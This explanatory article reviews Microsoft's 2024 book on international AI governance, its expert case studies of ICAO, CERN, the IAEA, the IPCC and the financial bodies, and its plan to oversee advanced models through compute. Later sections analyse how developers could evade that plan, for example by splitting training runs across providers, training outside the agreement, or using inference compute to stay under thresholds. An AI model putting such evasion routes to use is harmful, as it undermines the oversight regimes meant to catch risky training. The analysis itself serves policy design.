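# Microsoft's book "Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI" (2024)

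## What is the book, and who wrote it?

Microsoft's *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI* (2024) is a book of just under a hundred pages about how countries might govern artificial intelligence (AI) together. The company published it on 17 May 2024 and released an updated edition on 23 September. Eight outside experts contributed chapters on international organisations, most of them about particular organisations in civil aviation, particle physics, nuclear energy, climate science and finance. Microsoft wrote the rest, including a long opening chapter that sets goals for international AI governance and proposes a system for reaching them.

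The book's main claim is that people should worry less about which existing institution AI governance ought to resemble and more about which governance functions AI needs, as Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, write in the foreword to the May edition. A governance function is a job that an international body does, such as setting standards or building agreement among scientists, and Microsoft names four. The reasoning is that jobs and bodies do not match one to one. Aviation, nuclear energy and finance each have a body that sets standards, but the nuclear agency also inspects nuclear sites and helps countries that want to use nuclear power. A proposal that AI governance copy the nuclear agency therefore does not specify which of these jobs it should include.

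### The search for a model in 2023

The bodies Microsoft chose came from a public debate. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's founders called for an "IAEA for superintelligence", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes to detect any diversion of material to weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, proposed something closer to CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, contrasts Sunak's proposal with OpenAI chief Sam Altman's preference for an IAEA, as an example of how much advocates of a global AI agency differed. Others looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses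 climate research for governments.

These proposals called for very different institutions. An IAEA for AI would send inspectors, a CERN for AI would run a shared laboratory, and an IPCC for AI would write reports but have no power over anyone.

Researchers had begun sorting through proposals for international AI institutions well before Microsoft's book came out. On 11 July 2023, Ho (2023), writing for Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, announced a white paper on the "models and functions" of international institutions for advanced AI, and said that many discussions drew on analogies with aviation, particle physics and nuclear technology. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by the research group Legal Priorities Project, lists proposals including a UN research organisation for AI, an international supercomputing facility and several versions of a joint international AI project.

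By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single institution to govern AI had faded. The problems were too varied and the geopolitics too difficult for any one body, and many people expected a set of overlapping institutions instead. Two months later, when Microsoft argued for thinking in terms of functions, it was following a shift others had already made. The book's new material is its accounts of older institutions, some by people who had worked in them, and a fairly detailed plan from one of the companies it would bind.

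### From workshop to print

Smith and Crampton write that the stream of unfamiliar abbreviations made them curious. Microsoft used research and referrals from colleagues to find people who had studied the institutions or taken part in them. In October 2023 it brought them to its campus in Redmond, Washington, for a one-day workshop on what the institutions do, how they have changed and what AI governance might learn from them. Microsoft then pursued the many follow-up questions the workshop had raised. It also invited each expert to submit either a case study of an institution or a chapter on the theory of governance.

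Governments took several steps on AI in the seven months between the workshop and the book's publication. The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI at the end of October 2023, and Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit days later. In April 2024 Britain and the United States announced that their new AI safety institutes would work together. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The institutes' joint mission statement, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, describes them as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. Some have since changed their names, including Britain's, which is now the AI Security Institute.

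Microsoft was still revising the book's opening chapter about two weeks before publication, since the chapter covers the launch, on 2 May 2024, of a group of 49 countries that support the G7's work on AI. The book came out first as a PDF. An e-reader version was due on 28 May, and the order page, *Get your copy of Global Governance*, listed printed copies for two to four weeks after that.

### The September edition

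Over the following months Microsoft hosted or joined more than a dozen discussions of the book. Smith and Crampton (2024) added a note on what they had heard to *Global governance*, the blog post that had announced the first edition. Participants wanted a more explicit focus on strong science, particularly where policymaking had moved ahead of it. Some suggested looking at pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity for lessons on international governance. Many said old and new institutions were needed side by side, including a network of AI safety institutes, a series of AI summits and a report on the state of the science. Smith and Crampton write that the updated edition "reflects the insights shared in those conversations", but they do not list what they changed.

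Some of this was already in the May edition. In its opening chapter, Microsoft proposes a network of AI safety institutes, suggests using the summits to keep up momentum, and refers to the report on the state of the science. One of the six "key lessons" near the end is that policymaking works better when it rests on scientific or technical research. However, the May edition has no chapter on pharmaceuticals or cybersecurity.

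Microsoft's documented response to that suggestion came outside the book. In December 2024 its Office of Responsible AI gathered experts from eight fields, including pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity, and Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* lists feedback on the book among the things that shaped the group. Daniel Benamouzig and Daniel Carpenter wrote a case study on pharmaceuticals, and Stewart Baker wrote one on cybersecurity. Microsoft commissioned these after September, which suggests that the updated edition had nothing comparable, but the note does not confirm or rule this out. The later project is also narrower, since its case studies cover how each field tests for risk, whereas the participants had asked about lessons for international governance.

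The update came out around the UN General Assembly's September session. Three days before the update, in a post about the session, Microsoft (2024) pointed to the book as a record of "some of our thinking". A later Microsoft page still dates the e-book May 2024, so a reference to the book may mean either the May text or the update.

### Who wrote which chapter

The experts' chapters run from page 36 to page 90 of the May edition, a little over half of the book. The table gives the authors' positions as Microsoft described them at publication.

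| Part | Author | Standing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreword | Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton | Microsoft's president and its chief responsible AI officer | Origin of the book and its main claim |
| 1 | No named author | Microsoft | Goals, functions and a proposed system for AI |
| 2 | Julia C. Morse | Assistant professor of political science, University of California, Santa Barbara | History and theory of international organisations |
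| 3.1 | David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz | Aviation lawyers at the firm Cozen O'Connor | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO): sets safety standards for international civil aviation |
| 3.2 | Christopher Llewellyn Smith | Emeritus professor of theoretical physics, Oxford; director general of CERN, 1994–1998 | European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN): runs a shared laboratory for particle physics |
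| 3.3 | Trevor Findlay | Principal fellow, University of Melbourne; former member of a UN advisory board on disarmament | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, and assists with peaceful uses |
| 3.4 | Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona | Professor of geography, University of Arizona, and IPCC lead author; IPCC vice-chair and lead author | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC): assesses the state of climate research for governments |
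| 3.5 | Christina Parajon Skinner | Assistant professor, Wharton School, University of Pennsylvania | Bank for International Settlements (BIS): serves central banks and hosts the next two bodies. Basel Committee on Banking Supervision: sets standards for the safety of banks. Financial Stability Board (FSB): watches for risks to the whole financial system. Financial Action Task Force (FATF): sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing |
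| 4 | No named author | Microsoft | Closing reflections and key lessons |
| 5 | No named author | Microsoft | Survey of recent international work on AI |

Smith and Crampton call the contributors a global group, but judging by their posts, five of the eight work at American universities or an American law firm. Llewellyn Smith ran CERN, and Liverman and Sokona helped write IPCC reports, so they know their subjects from the inside but may also be loyal to those institutions. Heffernan and Schwartz practise aviation law, while Findlay, Morse and Skinner write as academics. Microsoft chose all eight for their knowledge of institutions and presents none as an AI specialist.

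In chapter 2, Morse distinguishes between formal and informal international organisations, which helps in understanding all the case studies. A formal organisation, such as ICAO, CERN or the IAEA, is based on a treaty between states. An informal one, such as FATF, is based on a non-treaty agreement among governments or regulators. It has no legal status, usually has fewer members, and often has little or no permanent staff. Morse counts more than 300 formal organisations and about 150 informal ones.

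The informal bodies in finance work through soft law, meaning agreed standards that have no legal force until each country writes them into its own law. Skinner explains that when the Basel Committee agrees how much capital banks should hold, American banks have no new duty until their regulators redraft the standard to fit the American system, publish the draft for comment and adopt a final rule.

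Chapters 1, 4 and 5 are Microsoft's own. In chapters 1 and 4 "we" means Microsoft, and chapter 5 is a plain chronicle of what the UN, the G7 and other groups had done on AI over the previous year. Smith and Crampton introduce the proposals of chapter 1 as "our ideas for concrete next steps", and they do not claim that the experts endorsed them. Llewellyn Smith's authority on CERN and Findlay's on the IAEA lend weight to the case studies but not to Microsoft's plan for AI, even though Microsoft based parts of the plan on those studies.

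The plan also relies on training compute, a measure that the older bodies never needed. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Models generally perform better when trained with more compute, so regulators use the total as a rough sign of which models deserve closer attention. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

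Microsoft selected the experts, hosted them, commissioned their chapters and holds the copyright. It is unclear whether Microsoft also paid them or had final say over their text. Smith and Crampton's foreword to the May edition doesn't address either point, and neither do the acknowledgements or the copyright notice. The acknowledgements thank the eight for having "contributed their time and knowledge", which could describe paid or unpaid work. Stating the terms would have helped readers, because Microsoft has a commercial stake in the rules under discussion. The omission is not evidence of interference, and Skinner was free to write that the closed workings of the financial bodies make it easy for outside interests to capture them, a point that a large company may not find convenient to print.

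## What do the experts say about existing institutions?

Morse's chapter gives the five case studies in the May edition a common vocabulary, taken from the political scientist Robert Keohane, who set out in *After Hegemony* (1984) what states gain from international organisations. In Morse's simplified version, these organisations spread information, give states more to lose by breaking rules and make cooperation easier. IPCC reports, for instance, give governments a shared account of climate change. FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and being listed is expensive. Regular meetings also let officials from different countries get to know each other, which makes the next agreement easier to reach.

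Morse also describes a shift from treaty-based organisations to informal bodies. Between 1945 and the end of the Cold War, the number of treaty-based organisations grew from 66 to 313. Since then states have mostly turned to informal bodies, whose number has more than doubled. Treaties take years to negotiate, and problems such as money laundering need specialised rules that officials can revise quickly. The Basel Committee could publish new standards for banks within about three years of the 2008 financial crisis because it had no treaty to amend. But informal bodies can become clubs of rich countries, which then have to work harder to win acceptance elsewhere.

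Morse draws five lessons for AI. The most important is to settle an institution's objective before designing it. If governments disagree about whether AI is dangerous, an assessment panel like the IPCC makes sense. If they agree on the dangers and good practice would deal with them, a standard-setter like the Basel Committee might be enough. If they expect some countries to ignore the standards, they need outsiders to enforce them, as happens with aviation and money laundering.

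Morse's second lesson is that powerful states have to lead, which in the past has usually meant the United States. The third is to start with a narrow agreement and expect it to grow. Morse suggests beginning with the use of AI to make biological weapons and leaving military AI for later. Countries don't need to agree on definitions first. They have negotiated 13 conventions and protocols against particular kinds of terrorism without agreeing on a definition of terrorism. The fourth lesson is that legal authority is not the same as practical effect. The UN Security Council can authorise the use of force but rarely does, while FATF, an informal body, has spread its recommendations to some 200 economies. Finally, any new AI body will have to fit in among hundreds of existing organisations, some of which will want a say.

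### Aviation

ICAO has no power to enforce its safety standards. Heffernan and Schwartz describe how it sets them. ICAO's Council of 36 member states refers a safety problem to a 19-person commission. One of the commission's 17 technical panels researches the problem and drafts a standard. The panel's experts come largely from industry and do not represent any state. The commission then finalises the draft, and the Council adopts it if two-thirds of its members agree. All 193 member states have three months to object. Unless a majority objects, the standard takes effect four months after adoption, and each country then has to write it into its own law.

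A country can tell ICAO that it will deviate from a standard, but other countries may eventually refuse approvals to its airlines. ICAO audits governments and publishes the results, and the countries with the largest aviation markets also act on their own audits. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico was not meeting ICAO standards and downgraded the country's safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. The FAA also sent experts to help, and restored the rating in September 2023. The audit concerned the Mexican government's oversight, but the airlines lost business, which presumably gave them a reason to press for reform.

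This works for safety because every country wants safe flights and few can afford to lose access to the American market. It has worked less well for aircraft emissions, where countries' interests differ. ICAO agreed on an offsetting scheme only after the European Union had lost patience and begun its own scheme. China and Russia declined to join the voluntary phase, which runs through 2026. Heffernan and Schwartz do not mention AI, so the lesson for AI comes from Morse, who warns that leaving enforcement to others works only if they have clear reasons to punish offenders.

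### Nuclear energy

The IAEA has far more intrusive powers. Each state under its safeguards declares what nuclear material it has, how much and where. About 200 inspectors check the declarations on site, and the agency uses seals, cameras, material samples and satellite images. Its 35-member board can report a state that it finds has broken its obligations to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

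Findlay explains that states without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the inspections compulsory for them in 1970, but not for the five states it recognised as nuclear powers. The IAEA introduced its most intrusive inspections after the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme in 1991. These remain optional, and Iran, Saudi Arabia and Brazil are among the countries that have not accepted them. Nuclear safety rules are weaker still. Even after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 (the May edition has 1996) and Fukushima in 2011, states did not agree to compulsory safety inspections.

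A report to the Security Council may also achieve little. The IAEA reported North Korea in 1993 for refusing a special inspection. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions until 2006, after the country tested a nuclear weapon. Morse dates the sanctions to 1996, which makes the Council's response seem ten years faster than it was.

Findlay's advice for AI comes largely from the IAEA's mistakes. The agency had little to do with the nuclear industry for decades, which mattered less when governments ran almost all of it. Companies lead AI development, so Findlay wants them involved from the start, and points to the International Labour Organization, where employers and unions are represented alongside governments. Findlay also warns against letting any single state block an agreement. The treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot enter into force until every country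 on a list of essential states has joined, and holdouts such as India and North Korea have kept its inspectors from working. Findlay thinks an AI agreement should go ahead with most of the main players and avoid the IAEA's permanent division between states that are allowed to have the technology and states that are not.

### Climate science

Governments take part in writing the IPCC's conclusions. They nominate most of the authors, who review published research without pay from the IPCC. Other scientists comment on the first draft and governments on the second. Government delegates then approve each sentence of the summary for policymakers. For the latest report on climate impacts, the authors cited 34,000 articles and answered 62,000 comments, mostly in their spare time, according to Liverman and Sokona.

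Government approval makes the IPCC's findings harder for governments to dismiss, but some governments use the approval process to weaken the findings. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference run a similar process, points out that scientists can veto changes that misstate the evidence. The greater danger is therefore that true statements are softened or left out. Liverman and Sokona report that scientists sometimes censor themselves, and that the IPCC avoids singling out countries or fossil-fuel companies for their emissions.

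The experts want anyone proposing an "IPCC for AI" to explain whether the most important knowledge about AI is in open, peer-reviewed literature. If companies and defence agencies hold much of it, the proposal would also need to show how a panel could use that knowledge without conflicts of interest or security risks. Another question is whether authors and governments could reach consensus. The experts worry most about delay. Annual greenhouse gas emissions rose from about 38 billion tonnes in 1988, when the UN founded the IPCC, to almost 55 billion in 2022, even though the IPCC's reports became increasingly confident.

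### Particle physics

CERN's members pay for a laboratory that none of them could afford alone. Each contributes cash in proportion to its average national income over the previous three years, and CERN buys most of what it needs through open bidding. Llewellyn Smith contrasts this with ITER, the international fusion project, where members supply components themselves. Several countries wanted to build parts of the same component, which raised costs and caused technical problems.

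CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. The director general may not take instructions from any government. The finance committee's recommendations need the support of countries that together pay 70% of the budget, so small contributors cannot outvote large ones. Amending the convention requires unanimity and ratification by every member. Llewellyn Smith counts this difficulty as a source of stability, but it would be a serious handicap for an AI body, whose subject changes every few months.

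Llewellyn Smith considers what CERN's rules could teach an organisation that governs AI, although a "CERN for AI" usually means a shared laboratory. He expects such an organisation would not need facilities that take decades to build. It could start quickly by attaching itself to an existing institution. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, could help bring rivals together, as it did for a Middle Eastern research centre whose members include Iran, Israel and Palestine. Companies might join as observers, since full membership alongside states would raise new problems.

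### Finance

The financial bodies rely on soft law, so their members have to check on one another. The Basel Committee publishes graded reviews of how countries apply its banking standards. FATF's assessors examine a country's laws and visit to see whether they work in practice. The FSB reviews its members too, and warns of new risks to the financial system, though Skinner finds it hard to say what effect the warnings have. The G20 countries set up the FSB in April 2009, in response to the financial crisis. (Skinner places the decision at their Cannes summit, which took place in 2011.)

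FATF has the strongest means of pressure. Since 2010 it has kept "black" and "grey" lists of countries that fail to meet its standards. The lists carry no official penalty, but banks elsewhere respond by charging customers from those countries more and delaying their payments. Morse, who has written a book on the subject, considers this pressure extremely effective at getting countries to comply.

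Skinner is more worried about who makes the rules. Unelected regulators agree on standards in bodies that no national legislature authorised, yet the standards often end up in national law. The public cannot easily find out who sits on the working groups or what interests those members have. Skinner concedes that soft law is quicker and more adaptable than treaties, and that some coordination may be better than none. But soft law needs political support at home to last, and stricter standards attract more questions about legitimacy. Strict AI safety standards would probably face the same problem.

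### Microsoft's four functions

In the opening chapter of the May edition, Microsoft sorts the work of these institutions into four governance functions that it thinks AI also needs.

| Governance function | Institutions | How they perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Managing global risks | IAEA, FSB | Nuclear inspections; early warnings about financial risks |
| Setting standards | ICAO, IAEA, Basel Committee, FSB, FATF | Expert drafting, followed by audits, peer review or pressure on reputations |
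| Building scientific consensus | IPCC | Assessments of published research |
| Widening access to resources | CERN, IAEA | A shared laboratory; technical help with nuclear energy |

The table accurately lists what the institutions in the case studies do, but it is less good at explaining why they work. The IAEA appears in three of the four rows, and Findlay's account suggests that these functions depend on each other, since states accepted inspections partly because they got technical help. Microsoft mentions this bargain, but only when discussing access to resources. If governments gave inspection to one AI body and technical help to another, the inspectors might have nothing to offer in return for being let in.

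Microsoft also praises the IPCC more than its own experts do. It calls the panel "an exemplary model" for building scientific consensus and describes volunteers producing peer-reviewed, policy-relevant reports, but leaves out the governments' approval of each sentence. Liverman and Sokona also regard the IPCC as an important model, so part of the difference is emphasis. But they warn that people who call for similar assessments of AI "sometimes idealize or misunderstand the IPCC". Their question about open literature bears directly on the function Microsoft wants to copy, because an AI panel would need information that companies like Microsoft keep to themselves.

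The experts disagree about FATF. Microsoft calls its peer review "nimble and effective", especially when countries that fall short face commercial consequences. Skinner reports that FATF has had more trouble than the Basel Committee getting countries to comply, because money laundering happens in many more places and some governments lack the means or the will to stop it. Microsoft's view is closer to Morse's. Both accounts could be right if listing countries pushes them to improve while compliance elsewhere stays patchy. Neither account shows that money laundering has declined. Skinner cites a UN estimate that criminals still launder 2–5% of world GDP each year.

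The chapters also leave unresolved how industry should be involved, a question in which Microsoft has a stake. Findlay wants industry involved early, while Skinner fears that special interests will capture bodies that work in private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, also lists industry capture as a risk for any AI institution modelled on the IAEA. One possible compromise comes from aviation, where industry experts help draft the standards but only governments vote on them. Even with such voting rules, an AI body would depend on a handful of companies for much of its expertise.

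### Are the analogies any use?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a DeepMind white paper published ten months before Microsoft's book, groups eight functions into four possible institutions: a scientific commission like the IPCC, a standards body like ICAO or FATF, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project like CERN. Microsoft instead uses CERN as a model for access, so the analogy depends heavily on which feature of CERN one compares.

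Ho and colleagues also discuss the risks at greater length. A standards body might be too slow for AI, and a joint safety project might draw researchers away from the companies whose models most need their attention. A scientific commission would have little settled research to assess, whereas 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment. Participants in the workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI but expected developers to press for cautious estimates of their systems' risks, as some governments have done with climate change. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

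The IAEA comparison attracts the most criticism. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Critics object that software is harder to track than uranium, that AI changes faster than institutions can, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about its dangers. Verification is the hardest of these problems. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no measurable equivalent. An "IAEA for AI" could therefore copy the agency's structure but be unable to check whether states comply.

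Defenders can answer part of this criticism. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the main powers already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security. It also notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, so an AI agency could start with a narrow scope too. Some of the works that Hatz reviewed propose monitoring the chips used to train AI, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once a developer releases a trained model, others can use it without repeating the training. Chip monitoring might therefore detect a large training run but miss how people later use the model.

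Hatz defends the analogies on different grounds, arguing that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases are very different. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve America's lead. That is a useful warning for anyone designing AI rules that would favour the countries already ahead, even if AI has little in common with nuclear weapons. Much of the experts' best material in Microsoft's book consists of such comparisons. Findlay, for example, concludes that AI may be even harder to govern than nuclear technology, but still thinks the IAEA's mistakes are worth studying.

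## What global system does Microsoft propose for AI?

In the opening chapter of the May edition, Microsoft divides AI governance into three layers: industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance. Industry standards turn what companies have learned from building and running AI systems into common practices, with contributions from academics and civil society. Governments build on those standards when they write laws, either for one sector such as health or for AI in general. International agreements also build on the standards, and deal with problems that countries cannot handle well alone. For example, someone could use a system developed in one country to launch a cyberattack from a second country on a third. Since both laws and agreements start from the standards, companies that help write the standards would have considerable influence over both.

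Microsoft wants the international layer to achieve three outcomes through the four governance functions from the case studies. The first is globally significant risk governance, which means managing severe safety and security risks that cross borders, such as AI help in making biological weapons. Microsoft's proposals on risk are by far the most demanding. The second is regulatory interoperability, which means that countries' rules fit together well enough for one product or safety process to satisfy several of them. The third is inclusive progress, which means broad access to AI's benefits and to the means of building AI.

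### From notification to licensing

The risk plan starts with a network of AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States had set up theirs in late 2023, and Japan, Singapore and Canada were creating their own. The institutes would agree on which risks call for joint action, how to test models for them and which safeguards work. The leading candidates for joint action were the use of AI for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over AI. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would help define the safeguards, much as outside experts do on ICAO's technical panels. The institutes would also accredit independent assessors.

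Developers would then have to notify their home government before training a highly capable model, meaning one above a threshold the institutes had agreed on. They would also explain how they were assessing and reducing the risks. Microsoft compares this to registering an aircraft.

Compute providers, such as cloud companies, would check that developers had notified their governments. Banks already follow know-your-customer rules, which require them to identify customers and watch for certain large transactions. Under a similar rule, a compute provider would ask for proof of notification and tell its own government whenever it gave a customer access to a very large amount of compute. Governments in the agreement would exchange these reports and match them with developers' notifications. For example, if a French company rented chips from an American provider, the company would have to notify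 the French government, and the provider would have to report the rental to the American government. If the French government received the American report but had no matching notification, it would know which company to question.

Microsoft would add stricter controls later, once the institutes have agreed on standards. Governments could then require safety measures and tests before a company develops or releases a highly capable model. Approval from the developer's home government, or from an accredited assessor, would count in the other participating countries. Compute providers would need a licence to supply computing power for training or hosting these models. To get one, they would have to know their customers, meet global security standards, and check that developers had safety approval. A developer without approval would struggle to find anywhere legal to train or run its model.

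Microsoft phrases nearly all of this as something governments "could" do. It proposes no threshold of its own and no penalties for a country that fails to enforce the rules.

### Two models and two thresholds

Microsoft notes that the EU and the United States had already chosen different thresholds. The AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above 10^26. Even the lower threshold implies a very large computer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024), a paper on using compute providers to help enforce AI rules, estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days.

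Consider two general-purpose models, one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the other with 2 × 10^26. On that estimate, they would need about 18,000 and 120,000 chips for the same 90 days. The table shows what each would face under the rules of 2024 and under Microsoft's plan, assuming the developer also offers the model in Europe. (The AI Act had not yet taken effect when the book came out.)

| Rules | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
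|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, threshold 10^25 | Presumed to pose systemic risk, so extra duties | Same |
| US executive order, threshold 10^26 | No report | Developer reports the training run, its security measures and its safety test results |
| Microsoft's plan with a threshold of 10^25 | Notification, compute provider's report and matching; later, safety approval and a licensed provider | Same |
| Microsoft's plan with a threshold of 10^26 | None of these duties | Notification, compute provider's report and matching; later, safety approval and a licensed provider |

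Microsoft's plan would make the most difference for the larger model. Under the American order, compute providers had to report large training runs only when the customer was foreign. American developers reported on themselves, and Heim and colleagues point out that the order specified no way to verify their reports. Under Microsoft's plan, the compute provider would also report to the government.

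Whether the smaller model is covered depends on the threshold, which Microsoft leaves to the institutes to set. They would have fewer thresholds to reconcile today, since President Trump has revoked the American executive order. Of the EU, US and British regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), only the EU's has a binding threshold in force.

Microsoft cautions that compute thresholds "do not directly indicate risky capabilities" and will probably need revision as training becomes more efficient. It expects tests of what models can do to supplement or replace the thresholds. But replacing them would be difficult under this plan. Developers have to give notice before training, when there is no finished model to test. Compute providers can measure how much compute a customer uses, but Heim and colleagues explain that providers cannot currently verify much more without access to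 the customer's code and data. Capability tests are well suited to deciding whether to approve a finished model, but the notification and matching steps would still need something that a compute provider can measure.

### Where the design came from

Microsoft credits ICAO and FATF with the basic idea that countries should agree on standards and each apply them at home. However, ICAO also audits governments, and FATF's members review one another. Microsoft's plan includes no such checks, so participating countries would have to trust that the others were supervising their developers properly.

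An earlier academic proposal is closer to the plan in its details. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to license three things: models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed firms and report when customers trained advanced models. Microsoft cites the paper only for the point that serious AI risks cross borders, but two of its twelve authors, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, worked at Microsoft. (The paper notes that it does not necessarily represent the views of its authors' employers.)

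Both plans have governments supervise their own companies, so that international inspectors cannot leak trade secrets to rival countries. The plans differ on enforcement. Trager and colleagues want certified countries to refuse AI products from uncertified ones and to stop exporting advanced chips to them. A country might even have to enact these trade rules to be certified, which would make the penalties automatic unless governments acted to stop them. Trager and colleagues cite FATF as evidence that such pressure works, since the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

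In its chapter, Microsoft proposes no import bans or export controls, even though it recognises that countries enforce aviation standards by restricting access to their markets. Leaving out trade measures makes the plan easier for governments to accept but gives reluctant countries less reason to join.

Heim and colleagues, whose paper Microsoft cites on privacy, argue that compute providers can protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off customers who break the rules. Microsoft's licensing scheme gives providers all four of these roles.

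Heim and colleagues also warn of a conflict of interest that Microsoft's chapter does not discuss. When a compute provider and a developer are the same firm or close partners, both gain from rapid progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. The paper's examples include OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Comparing the provider's report with the developer's achieves little if both have the same interests, so Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

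### Could developers get around it?

A developer with its own chips in a country outside the agreement would have no government to notify and no compute provider to report it. Microsoft would let developers outside the agreement voluntarily notify a participating government, but a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to do so. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in a few countries could also push risky projects into countries with laxer rules. Some governments might use lax rules to attract these projects, as Ireland has used low taxes to attract multinationals.

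One option is to start with a club of like-minded countries. Trager and colleagues expect that a club could act faster and its members would trust each other with more information, though other countries would be less likely to see its standards as legitimate. Heim and colleagues suggest that members sell advanced chips only to countries that accept the rules. That would give outsiders a strong reason to join, but it could hurt the American chip industry. It would also work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in making the chips.

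Customers and governments may also object to the reports because they would show who is training a large model and where. That information is commercially sensitive, and some governments will treat it as a matter of national security. Microsoft concedes in a note that know-your-customer rules need careful calibration for these reasons. Heim and colleagues reply that compute providers already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Very few customers use enough computing power to matter. Providers could also keep their records private unless they suspected a violation, although governments would then have no routine reports to match.

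Secrecy between states is harder to handle. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. Europe's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. For allies, Heim and colleagues propose that a provider report to the customer's own government, which could then share some of the information. Rivals such as the United States and China would need much more trust than they have.

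A developer might also split a training run among several compute providers to keep each share below the threshold. Heim and colleagues consider this impractical, because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, and hiding it would take more than ten providers. But that is true only of a model far above the threshold. The developer of the 2 × 10^26 model would need only three providers to keep each share below 10^26. A better defence, which the paper also recommends, is to track how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much it uses in total. A customer renting 120,000 chips would stand out even if it moved to another provider after a month.

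### Do compute thresholds still work?

Better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold, but they would then have to supervise more developers, including smaller ones, and could no longer say that the rules affect only a handful of large companies. They would not need to know trade secrets to adjust the threshold because, as Trager and colleagues point out, they could estimate how efficient training has become from the compute that developers report and their models' test scores.

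Microsoft's chapter does not discuss a problem that has become more serious since it was written: inference compute, the calculation a model does each time someone uses it. Since late 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason for longer before they answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb, in which each order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

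Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × added orders of magnitude of inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would therefore perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). By the same rule, the 3 × 10^25 model in the table would match the 2 × 10^26 model if given about 15 times its usual inference compute. With a notification threshold of 10^26, a developer could get the larger model's performance without notifying anyone.

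The rule is only approximate. Ord notes that extra inference helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and that many techniques stop improving results after a certain point. But developers were already raising that limit. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

Regulators could try to count inference compute as well. Ord objects that a threshold would then depend on how people use a model, whereas existing thresholds apply to the model itself. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) raises practical difficulties: the benefits of inference vary with the task and the model, several organisations may run the same AI agent without knowing about each other, and some agents keep learning while they work, which blurs the line between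 training and use. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models that have learned to make good use of inference, but admits this would make the rules more complicated.

Ansari reviews the debate and concludes that compute thresholds still help decide which models deserve a closer look, but cannot govern what happens after training. None of the three regimes in that comparison counts the compute used for inference. Ansari also assesses 20 ways of overseeing models in use and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. Microsoft's licences would cover hosting as well as training, so governments could build some of these methods into the licences. But as long as highly capable models are defined by their training compute, the licences would miss models that become powerful through inference.

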